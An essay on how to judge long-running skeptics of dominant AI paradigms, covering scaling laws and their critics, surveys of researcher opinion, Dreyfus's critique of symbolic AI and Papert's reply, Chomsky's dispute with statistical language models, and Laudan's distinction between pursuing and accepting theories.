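# When long-running skeptics of a dominant AI paradigm prove right or wrong

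## Scaling, its critics and what makes a paradigm dominant

A persistent critic of a scientific field argues publicly, for many years, that its leading approach is mistaken or insufficient. Artificial intelligence (AI) has had such critics in every period of its history. The best known are the researchers who kept working on neural networks from the 1970s to the 2000s, when most of their colleagues had given up on the idea. Many of them lived to see neural networks take over the field. Other critics held out just as long and were wrong. Since about 2020 the leading approach has been scaling, which means improving AI models mainly by using more computing power, more data and larger networks. Scaling now has persistent critics too. Judging them requires knowing what they disagree with, and the term "the dominant paradigm" is too vague to make that clear.

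The current use of the word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, and his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn observed that mature sciences spend little time testing their own foundations. A community agrees on a few model achievements, such as Newton's treatment of planetary motion, and students learn by solving problems that resemble them. A paradigm consists of these achievements and the methods and standards that go with them. It determines which problems researchers work on and what counts as success. Kuhn called work inside a paradigm "normal science". Researchers mostly set aside anomalies, the problems that resist solution. If enough anomalies come to look serious, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, rival approaches get a hearing, and the community may adopt a new paradigm. Critics can be hard to judge because, as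 Kuhn added, the two camps may also disagree about standards, in which case no neutral test can decide between them.

AI fits this picture only roughly. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the field never settled what intelligence is. Each research program therefore tended to judge progress by its own standards. For most of its history, AI has also had two parallel traditions, with funding and prestige moving between them.

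In symbolic AI, dominant from the 1960s to the 1980s, programmers write facts and if-then rules in explicit symbols, and the program derives conclusions from them. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes an example from the 1970s in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into a diagnostic program with hundreds of rules. A person can read such a program and see why it reached its conclusion. But the program lacked any expertise that the doctors could not put into words, and rules fail in cases that nobody foresaw.

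Connectionism builds intelligence from networks of simple units whose connections change through learning. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early example, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal. A learning procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many examples, the network can do the task, though nobody has written a rule for it. Connectionism had lost most of its support by the early 1970s. It regained strong support after 2012 as deep learning, which uses networks with many layers.

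A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. Developers then train the model further to be useful. At first, they mostly did this by rewarding answers that people liked. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks such as coding and mathematics, and a program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones.

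### What scaling promises

The case for scaling rests on an unusually regular measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and plotted their prediction error against the computing power that went into training. Prediction error here is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token: it is zero for a perfect predictor and grows as the model is more often surprised. The points fell close to a power law,

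L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where L is the error, C the computing power and C₀ a constant. Multiplying the computing power by ten therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, wherever on the curve one starts. Take a model with an error of 3.00:

| Computing power | Prediction error | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9% |
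| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |

Reducing the error by about 0.3 takes 9 extra units of computing power the first time, 90 the second and 900 the third. Halving the error would take about a million times the original amount. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, and a company that can forecast how much its next billion dollars will reduce the error has a reason to spend it. In 2022 a team at DeepMind revised the earlier guidance, finding that developers should increase the data in step with the size of the network. The team also added a constant to the formula to represent the part of the error that no amount of computing power can remove, since text is never fully predictable.

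A scaling law relates computing power to prediction error, but it doesn't predict which skills a model will have at a given error. Nguyen counts the effect of added computing power among the regularities of deep learning that hold reliably only in closely related settings, and contrasts them with gravity, which works the same way on Earth as between the planets. So an enthusiast and a critic can accept the same curve and still disagree about what models trained with more computing power will be able to do.

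Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for scaling in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). The essay reviews the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He argued that in each field, researchers made short-term gains by building in human knowledge, then lost to simpler programs that made better use of growing computing power. He concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Readers who cite the essay in support of scaling often overlook that it recommends search and learning in general, not LLMs.

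The scaling hypothesis goes further than either the power law or the essay. Its strong version is that existing methods, with enough computing power and data, are sufficient for general intelligence. Its weak version is that they will also need a small number of new ideas. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is between the two, and puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. Both versions go well beyond the claim that larger models will keep improving for a while, which most leading researchers accept, including many whom journalists describe as sceptics.

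### The critics

Seven people come up again and again in this dispute.

- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training examples and need explicit symbols alongside them.
- Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and until 2025 Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that LLMs lack an adequate world model, a learned internal representation that predicts how an environment will change.
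- Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a system which learns only from the form of text cannot learn what the text means.
- François Chollet, a former Google researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which a high score on familiar tasks does not measure.
- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ties intelligence to a body that acts in the real world.
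- Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds that LLMs generate plausible plans but cannot guarantee that they are correct, and so need an outside checker.
- Sutton himself objects that LLMs imitate what people have written, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn from the results of its own actions.

Scaling's critics disagree about what should change. Marcus wants more built-in structure and Sutton wants less, so evidence for one view could well count against the other. LeCun proposes a different kind of neural network, which would still need a lot of data.

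### Opinion, money and results

An approach can dominate a field in at least three ways: most researchers may believe in it, it may receive most of the money and computing power, or it may produce the best results. Kuhn's account makes these easy to confuse because they usually coincided in the sciences he described, but they have diverged in AI.

Money is the easiest part of a paradigm's dominance to see. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts US investment in AI at $285.88 billion for 2025. That figure covers more than LLMs, but alternatives have raised far less. The publication Transformer lists about $1 billion each for LeCun's company AMI Labs, for World Labs and for Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing pure reinforcement learning, along with $310 million for Odyssey, a maker of world models. Unreasonable Labs, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods,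 raised $13.5 million. Together these come to about one percent of the US total. The comparison is rough because it mixes years and countries and leaves out the world models that Google DeepMind and Meta build in-house.

The results also favour scaling. In November 2026, a panel of twelve experts convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI judged that scaling had powered the main advances of the previous five years (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, a test in which software agents operate a computer, rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, compared with a human baseline of 72.35%. No rival approach showed comparable gains on general tasks.

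The most careful evidence on researchers' opinions comes from Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, they asked respondents to agree or disagree with about thirty contested statements, then to predict what share of the field would agree, in bands of twenty percentage points. The predictions made it possible to compare what researchers believed with what they thought their colleagues believed. The survey targeted anyone with at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, 6,323 people in all, of whom 327 (about 5%) completed it.

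One statement amounted to a strong scaling hypothesis for language: that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would practically solve any important problem in NLP. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, but 17% did, the largest gap for any statement. They also underestimated how many thought the field focused too much on scale, predicting 58% on average when the figure was 72%. Half believed that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% believed the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. Respondents underestimated support for both views.

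The statement about scaling is extreme because it covers "any important problem", so a believer in the weak hypothesis could readily reject it. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The format also exaggerates the gap somewhat. The true figure of 17% lay in the lowest band, so anyone who guessed the wrong band guessed too high. This explains the direction of the error better than its size. The survey predates ChatGPT. Its sample was 73% academic and 58% American, and many respondents had heard of it through Twitter.

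Still, such a misperception has consequences even if its true size was smaller. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who thinks everyone else believes in scale and may drop a different idea for fear of the reviewers. They suspected that public discussion of scaling did not reflect the views of the field as a whole.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked its community a broader question for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 senior researchers. Of the 475 survey respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in corporate research. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Many outlets repeated this figure, including TechSpot in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing*.

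The 76% figure is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Respondents chose which topics to answer, with slightly over 55% taking the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and embodiment, so the figure may not represent 76% of all 475 respondents. The sample also seems to lean toward older traditions. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and a poll of engineers at the large AI companies would probably not find the same. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. RLVR was only beginning to spread while the panel worked, and it is unclear whether respondents in 2024 who doubted that bigger text predictors would suffice counted it as a current approach.

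No 2026 survey appears to have repeated the question, and the closest substitutes asked about other things. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polls experts and skilled forecasters, defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. Its median date in the spring of 2026 was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. That late date is consistent with doubts about scaling, but the panel was asked when AGI would come, not how. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models, but they could want that because they expect scaling to succeed or because existing systems already do harm. The Stanford panel of November 2026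 came closest to judging scaling as a method. According to Constantin, it found that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and had become too expensive, and it expected the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. But the panel had only twelve members, and at least one of them, its chair Michael Wooldridge, had also sat on the AAAI panel.

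Expert opinion can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). According to the same review, the wording of a question changes the answers substantially, and such surveys may attract optimists. The AAAI sample may well lean the other way, because it includes many academics who lack the computing power to take part in scaling.

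Whether a critic of scaling counts as a dissenter depends on whether one looks at opinion or investment. In early 2025 LeCun told the news agency AFP that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI. Fortune (2025), which carried the story, contrasted this with the forecasts of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and noted that most academics in the field seemed to agree with LeCun. Yet only a small share of the money backed his view, and his own employer was spending heavily on scaling. Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel who called the vast investments in scaling "misplaced", was in much the same position. In 2022 only 17% of researchers accepted the strong hypothesis, though their colleagues thought nearly half the field did.

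Other critical claims had less support. In 2022, 51% of the NLP researchers surveyed said that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, so about half disagreed with Bender. Prominent figures were also divided, including LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Nguyen contrasts LeCun's remark that current systems are less smart than a house cat with Hinton's view that LLMs are intelligent and understand what they read. A critic can therefore have most of the field's agreement on one claim and little on another. The 76% agreed only with the narrow claim that scaling alone will not reach AGI, so the figure does not support Marcus or Bender in general.

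A company may spend heavily on scaling, whatever its researchers believe about AGI, because larger models earn revenue and beat competitors this year. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new designs for AI models, as Transformer reports. Firms can hedge in this way without moving most of their computing power away from scaling.

### How benchmarks narrowed the field

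In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that a change in how AI researchers measured progress led so much of the field to work on scale, even if many doubted that it was enough. The two social scientists drew on interviews, archives and a computational analysis of research up to 2021.

They distinguish two ways of evaluating science. In "organic" evaluation, researchers judge each other's work slowly, through peer review, citation and use, and weigh many qualities at once, including accuracy, simplicity, explanation and cost. In "formal" evaluation, as in clinical trials, a central standard reduces these qualities to one or a few measurable values. Most sciences use both, with formal tests mainly in applied work.

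From the 1950s to the late 1980s, government funders gave AI researchers large grants with little oversight, and the researchers pursued many theories of how to make a machine think. According to Koch and Peterson, competing camps of researchers became unproductively tribal, the projects did not live up to their promises, and funding contracted in the 1980s. The US government then steered the field toward benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared dataset with known answers, and the program that predicts the most answers correctly wins. Funders could see progress on tasks they cared about, newcomers could contribute without first taking a side on the nature of intelligence, and researchers could claim an advance without settling theoretical disputes. Statistical methods did well on benchmarks because they were designed to predict from examples.

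After 2012 deep learning did better still. Koch and Peterson say this happened because it was uniquely able to benefit from large datasets and faster computers, "not because of any major intellectual advancement". Technology companies, which had both, replaced the government as the main outside influence on the field. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, in which, as with a single crop, yields are very high but variety is lost. Researchers did less work on other approaches and gave less attention to qualities that accuracy scores leave out, such as whether anyone can explain a model's output or how much energy it uses.

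Koch and Peterson also stress that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up much of their freedom to set their own agenda, which counts against the common belief that science advances best when researchers follow their curiosity. Their history can show that other lines of research lost ground, but no amount of archival work could show that those lines would have produced anything comparable with the same resources. A defender of scaling can reply that the field narrowed because researchers had found what works.

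The history does show that "best results" is a less neutral standard than it appears, because someone chose what to measure. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 88% of the researchers said the field focused too much on benchmark performance, more than said it focused too much on scale. They again underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed.

Benchmarks can help or hinder a persistent critic. A group with an unfashionable method can win an argument quickly if the method scores higher on the accepted test, as neural-network researchers did in 2012, when their program AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But benchmarks don't help a critic who thinks the test measures the wrong thing. Someone who thinks that LLMs learn wastefully, or do not understand what they produce, has no score to point to while the scores of the leading approach keep rising. Chollet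 responded to this problem by writing his own benchmark.

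## What it means for a skeptic to be right

Even a test that both sides accept may not settle whether a critic was right, because that depends on four separate questions: what the critic claimed; whether the claim applied to one method, a family of methods, or any machine; by what date it was supposed to hold; and what reason the critic gave for it.

Suppose an engineer in 1900 had said that no steam-powered aeroplane would carry a passenger by 1910, because no engine could lift its own weight. The prediction would have come true, although the reason was false. If the engineer had predicted this of all aeroplanes, the prediction would have been false too, since the Wright brothers carried a passenger in 1908.

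A skeptic's claim has to make clear what would prove it wrong. "No program will beat the world champion" does this, but someone who says "machines cannot really play chess" can dismiss any defeat by raising the standard for real play. Critics take their evidence from existing programs, but their conclusions often cover programs that nobody has written yet. The more programs a claim covers, the easier it is to refute, since one success by any method is enough. Anyone could check "not by 1967" in 1967, but "never" can be refuted and never confirmed, so a critic who gives no date can look right for decades before being proved wrong.

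A skeptic's reason for doubt matters because people also want the skeptic's advice about the next case. The engineer of 1900, for example, would not have been able to help anyone designing a helicopter.

### Dreyfus's case against the digital computer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and then Berkeley, criticised AI for about fifty years. He first targeted the confidence of symbolic AI's founders. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

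Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell led an AI program at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. RAND recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the program through his brother Stuart, who also worked there (Brey, 2001). His scathing evaluation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had obtained mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

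He found that early success gave way to unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work on logic using heuristics, or rules of thumb, but a program by Hao Wang that used no heuristics proved all 52 in under five minutes. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their chess program. That same year Herbert Gelernter, who had written a geometry program, said that hardly any expert still doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but 1963 came without machines doing so. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is.

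Dreyfus traced these difficulties to three abilities that people have and the programs lacked. One is what he called fringe consciousness. A chess player thinking aloud first notices that a rook is undefended, then works through possible moves. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player can hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus concluded that cues from the whole board direct the player's attention without the player considering them one by one.

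People can also tell what is essential in a problem. One of Newell and Simon's programs planned proofs by ignoring unimportant steps, but the programmers had already sorted its twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

The remaining ability is tolerance of ambiguity, which he illustrated with a sentence from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel: "The box was in the pen." If a child has been looking for a toy box, a reader immediately takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A programmer could add that fact to a database, but such facts are endless, and neither a person nor a machine could search through them all to understand one sentence.

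Dreyfus predicted from this analysis that computers would do well at rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and at simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses. He expected little progress in chess, go and difficult proofs, which have exact rules but too many possibilities to enumerate. He thought translation, riddles and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns were out of reach, and that progress on them "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He did not extend this claim to every conceivable machine, because he accepted that the brain is a physical device that produces intelligent behaviour. He also granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics, but nobody knew the equations, and solving them would take far too long.

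Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, extended the argument to book length and attributed four assumptions to AI researchers:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works through discrete operations, like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, whether or not people use such rules themselves.
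- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts, each logically independent of the others.

Dreyfus thought neurophysiology had already refuted the biological assumption, because neurons combine graded signals as well as firing all-or-nothing pulses. He argued mainly that the other assumptions led to a regress. If people needed a further rule to apply each rule, they could never begin. Context raises the same difficulty. Whether a knife matters, and how, depends on the setting, such as a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight. A program has to recognise the setting from its features, but which features are relevant depends on a wider setting still. Dreyfus did not think this proved AI impossible, but he objected that researchers treated as axioms hypotheses that were "to be tested by the success of such work".

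### The response, and a game of chess

Simon said he resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage". According to Dreyfus, participants at a 1966 RAND meeting called the report "sinister" and "dishonest". J. C. R. Licklider of IBM defended one of its recommendations, that people and computers should work together. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied that it was "unprincipled" to associate oneself with any of Dreyfus's conclusions. Dreyfus later recalled that his AI colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought Dreyfus was wrong but that his colleagues were behaving childishly, so he made a point of eating with Dreyfus in public.

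Dreyfus had been harsh as well. Besides comparing AI to alchemy, he had accused Simon and Newell of keeping silent about their chess program's defeats while others exaggerated its strength. The historian Daniel Crevier thought researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's criticisms much earlier if he had put them less aggressively.

In 1965 Dreyfus had also written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence alone, but in the surrounding argument he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that a boundary was near.

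Papert (1968) argued in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that if Mac Hack did not count as significant progress, then Dreyfus was claiming only that machines would not be champions, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluded. If it did count, Papert argued, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed here, and nobody had reason to trust it elsewhere.

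Papert also separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to conflate: that a limit exists somewhere, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was close. A limit far beyond human performance would be no reason to stop work. And the failures of small early machines were weak evidence about what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do, a possibility that Dreyfus never considered. The title of one section of the memo, "Which Cannot Do What?", sums up the question of claim and reach. Papert's was the best contemporary reply to Dreyfus, though he also objected to anyone crediting Dreyfus with a single good idea.

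### Scoring Dreyfus

In 2007 the writer Nicholas Fearn quoted Dreyfus as saying, "I figure I won and it's over". Since LLMs arrived, admirers have again presented him as vindicated. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* compares this revival to a conspiracy theory and answers it with Papert's memo. Whether Dreyfus won depends on which of his claims is considered.

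| What Dreyfus claimed | Reach | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's forecasts will fail | The feats Simon named | 1967 | Right on chess and theorems |
| Explicit rules will not reproduce everyday skill | Symbolic programs | None | Right so far |
| Chess programs are close to their limit | Digital computers | "Near" | Wrong |
| Translation and the recognition of varied patterns need another kind of computer | Digital computers | None | Wrong |
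| A machine needs a body to use language | Any machine | None | Wrong about performance, disputed about understanding |

Simon's record is almost the reverse. He was right about what computers would eventually do in chess and mathematics but wrong by decades about when. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open for about sixty years, and in 2026 AI systems proved far more important theorems. Simon's forecast about psychology did better. Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that it had partly come true, because many psychologists had begun to describe the mind in terms borrowed from computing.

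Dreyfus deserves more credit for being right about explicit rules than about the dates, since many people could have guessed that ten years was too short. He said which tasks would resist hand-written rules and explained why. Programmers never wrote enough rules to translate well or to recognise faces in varied conditions, and learning from examples eventually solved both problems. By 1993, according to Crevier, AI researchers had given up the psychological assumption. They did so for their own reasons, and Pamela McCorduck, another historian of the field, thought that their progress owed nothing to Dreyfus. Still, if his 2007 remark referred to the symbolic AI of the 1960s, he had a good case.

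Dreyfus returned to chess five years after losing to Mac Hack and made his position worse. He wrote that the program seemed to have reached saturation, and that this was to be expected "given the limitations of digital computers". This time he was offering a general explanation, and it was mistaken. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second and succeeded by what Dreyfus called "counting out", on a scale he had not imagined. Papert's remark about the size of computers was the correct reply.

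A later chess program partly supports Dreyfus's reasoning. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Its neural network had learned from millions of games of self-play which moves looked promising, so its search could concentrate on those. This resembles Dreyfus's account of a player who first notices an interesting part of the board and then calculates. AlphaZero therefore supports what he said about skill, but it counts against what he said about digital computers, because it showed that one can acquire something like this ability. Deep Blue also counts against what he said about computers, since it had reached the top without that ability.

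Neural networks in general have the same double effect, because Dreyfus's argument relied on an unstated inference. He observed that a digital computer works with discrete, exactly defined elements, and inferred that its program must represent the world as discrete, exactly defined facts. Neural networks are a counterexample, because every operation in them is exact arithmetic, yet few individual weights stand for any fact about boxes or pens. Papert had made the logical point in 1968 with the example of an x, which can be perfectly definite as a symbol and still leave open which number it stands for.

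The network also avoids a problem that Dreyfus described in 1965. If each word's meaning depends on the words around it, a program seems to need the meaning of every word before it can work out any of them. An LLM instead adjusts its representation of each word over many layers, using the words before it, so "pen" can shift by degrees towards "playpen". This is a kind of ambiguity tolerance that runs on ordinary digital chips.

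Dreyfus came close to seeing the possibility. In 1972 he noted that a digital computer could simulate a net of randomly connected neurons, and that such a program would be "in no sense a heuristic program". He also left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn. Yet he ended the book by looking forward to "nondigital automata" in the long run. In the 1980s, when neural networks were regaining support, he defended them. He and his brother wrote an essay (Dreyfus and Dreyfus) contrasting a school that relied on logic and problem solving with one that relied on statistics and learning. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, reads the essay as a defence of the holistic ideas behind the networks. If Dreyfus had claimed in 1965 only that computers would have to learn skills instead of receiving them as rules, he would now look prescient, but he claimed much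 more, and the additional claims were wrong.

The part of Dreyfus's wider position that remains is his argument about the body. In 1972 he wrote that no machine could use natural language or recognise complicated patterns without a body that made it "at home in the world". LLMs have no bodies, yet they translate, solve riddles and hold conversations. Dreyfus had said a machine needed a body to do these things at all, and that claim failed. A defender can answer that LLMs don't understand what they write, but that is a different claim and much harder to test.

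In *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), the sociologist Harry Collins accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but saw serious faults in the reasoning underlying them. He attributed language ability mainly to belonging to a community of speakers, and much less to each speaker's own body. A program that learns fluent language from vast amounts of other people's writing fits his explanation better than Dreyfus's, though reading what a community has written is not the same as belonging to it. Before 2012, both explanations would have predicted that machines would handle language badly, so only a machine that handled it well could provide evidence for one over the other.

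### Chomsky, and what a language model is for

Dreyfus and his opponents at least agreed that a machine that played good chess would be evidence against him. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the builders of statistical language models do not agree on what would count as evidence, and their dispute is nearly seventy years old.

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Both strings are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky inferred that any statistical model would reject both on the same grounds. He concluded that being grammatical has nothing to do with being probable. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion "under any known interpretation", which limited the claim to interpretations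 known at the time.

Chomsky's argument holds for a model that only counts which words have followed which, but not for one that generalises. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira described a simple model that sorted words into classes according to the words around them. After training on newspaper text, it rated "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse. It didn't need to have seen "green ideas", because it had seen many similar words in that order. Chomsky was right about the crudest statistical models but wrong about statistical models in general. LLMs, which assign a probability to every possible next token, are another counterexample.

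But Chomsky had a second objection, which does not depend on how well the models perform. At a symposium at MIT in 2011 he said the field had adopted a strange notion of success, in which a model succeeds by approximating unanalysed data. In an interview the next year he compared this to replacing physics with a huge collection of videos of what happens outside the window. A computer might use them to predict the next scene very well without anyone learning the laws of motion.

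Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, answered Chomsky in an essay, "On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning". He agreed that engineering success is not the same as science, but thought it good evidence that a model has captured something real. The title alludes to the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between two approaches to statistics. Some statisticians assume a simple mechanism and estimate its few parameters. Others treat the mechanism as unknown and complicated, and judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. Norvig argued that language needs the second approach because it is a product of history and full of exceptions. Under Chomsky's theory, for instance, English speakers may not leave out the subject of a sentence, but Norvig pointed to everyday remarks such as "Not gonna do it." A probabilistic model can represent how often and in what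 circumstances speakers do this, whereas a yes-or-no rule has to treat it as an error or an exception.

Norvig's case was strong on description but weaker on Chomsky's main concern, which was why children acquire language so quickly and why human languages share some patterns and never show others. A model that reproduces English, including its exceptions, may not explain either.

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in a paper that modern language models "refute Chomsky's approach to language". Chomsky and his followers had long maintained that the speech children hear is too poor a guide to grammar, so children must be born with much of the structure. Piantadosi replied that LLMs acquire grammar from text with no grammatical rules built in. He also argued that LLMs are genuine theories of language because they make precise predictions about any sentence, which he said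 no theory in Chomsky's tradition can do.

Linguists answered quickly. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz pointed out that LLMs train on vastly more language than any child hears. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while a recent LLM trains on trillions of tokens, so an LLM's success cannot show that a child could learn from so little. Roni Katzir argued that LLMs are poor theories of human linguistic ability because they confuse what is ungrammatical with what is merely unlikely, and because they don't explain why languages across the world resemble each other. These replies defend Chomsky's claim about children, but LLMs still count against the stronger claim, common before they appeared, that no general learning method could pick up grammar from examples at all.

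Researchers have tested one part of the dispute experimentally. In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. If so, we can learn nothing from them about why humans have the languages they do. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training small models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions had the words out of order, and in another the marker for a verb's ending came exactly four words after the verb, a counting rule that no known language uses. The models learned ordinary English more readily, contrary to what Chomsky had said.

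In 2025 Imry Ziv, Katzir and two colleagues repeated the test with more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases the model learned the real language and its impossible version about equally well, and no measure cleanly separated real languages from impossible ones. For now this wider test favours Chomsky, though it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the result may depend on the architecture. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models" (2025) that LLMs can inform theories of how people learn and process language without replacing them.

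Chomsky's two objections should therefore be judged separately. His early forecast of what statistical models could do was much too sweeping, and it failed. His claim that prediction is not explanation includes no date and no task that a machine might perform, so no improvement in LLMs can refute it. It is also useless as a forecast, because it gave nobody in 1957 or 2011 a reason to expect statistical models to perform badly. Experiments can test only narrower questions. For example, researchers could build a model that learns grammar from the amount of speech a child hears and has trouble with the kinds of languages that humans never speak. Piantadosi would then have much of the evidence he needs about children, but Chomsky could still ask which principles inside the model explain those results.

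## When persistence against the majority is reasonable

We can judge Dreyfus and Chomsky in hindsight, but a researcher who disagrees with the majority has to decide what to do before anyone knows who is right. Even the eventual result would not show whether the decision was reasonable, because luck affects who turns out to be right. Persistence differs from stubbornness in how the researcher treats the evidence along the way.

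### Working on an idea without believing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it because it may prove fruitful. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) uses the philosopher Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit, which includes stating an idea precisely, relating it to other ideas, applying it to new areas, and working out and testing its consequences. A physicist can do all of this with a theory she thinks is probably false.

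The standards for working on a theory differ from those for believing it. An analogy is a poor reason to believe a theory, but it can be a good reason to spend a year on it, especially when there is little evidence yet. A field can also sensibly have people working on two incompatible theories, even though both cannot be true. So a majority may be right to reject an idea while a few people are right to keep working on it. Those few go wrong if they start treating their reasons for working on the idea as reasons for believing it.

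Laudan proposed that scientists accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. A young approach can therefore be worth pursuing long before it catches up. But solved problems are hard to count. Planetary motion, for example, could be counted as one problem or eight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* notes. As von Eckardt (1990) states Laudan's rule for pursuit in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, progressing faster than every rival is enough to make a tradition worth pursuing. This does not imply that working on a slower one is irrational.

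Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh what an idea might yield, and how likely that is, against the cost of investigating it. Physicists could justify searching for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider because either finding it or ruling it out would be a major result. Few unfashionable ideas offer such a guarantee, but some are cheap enough to test that they can be worth pursuing even when they are unlikely to succeed.

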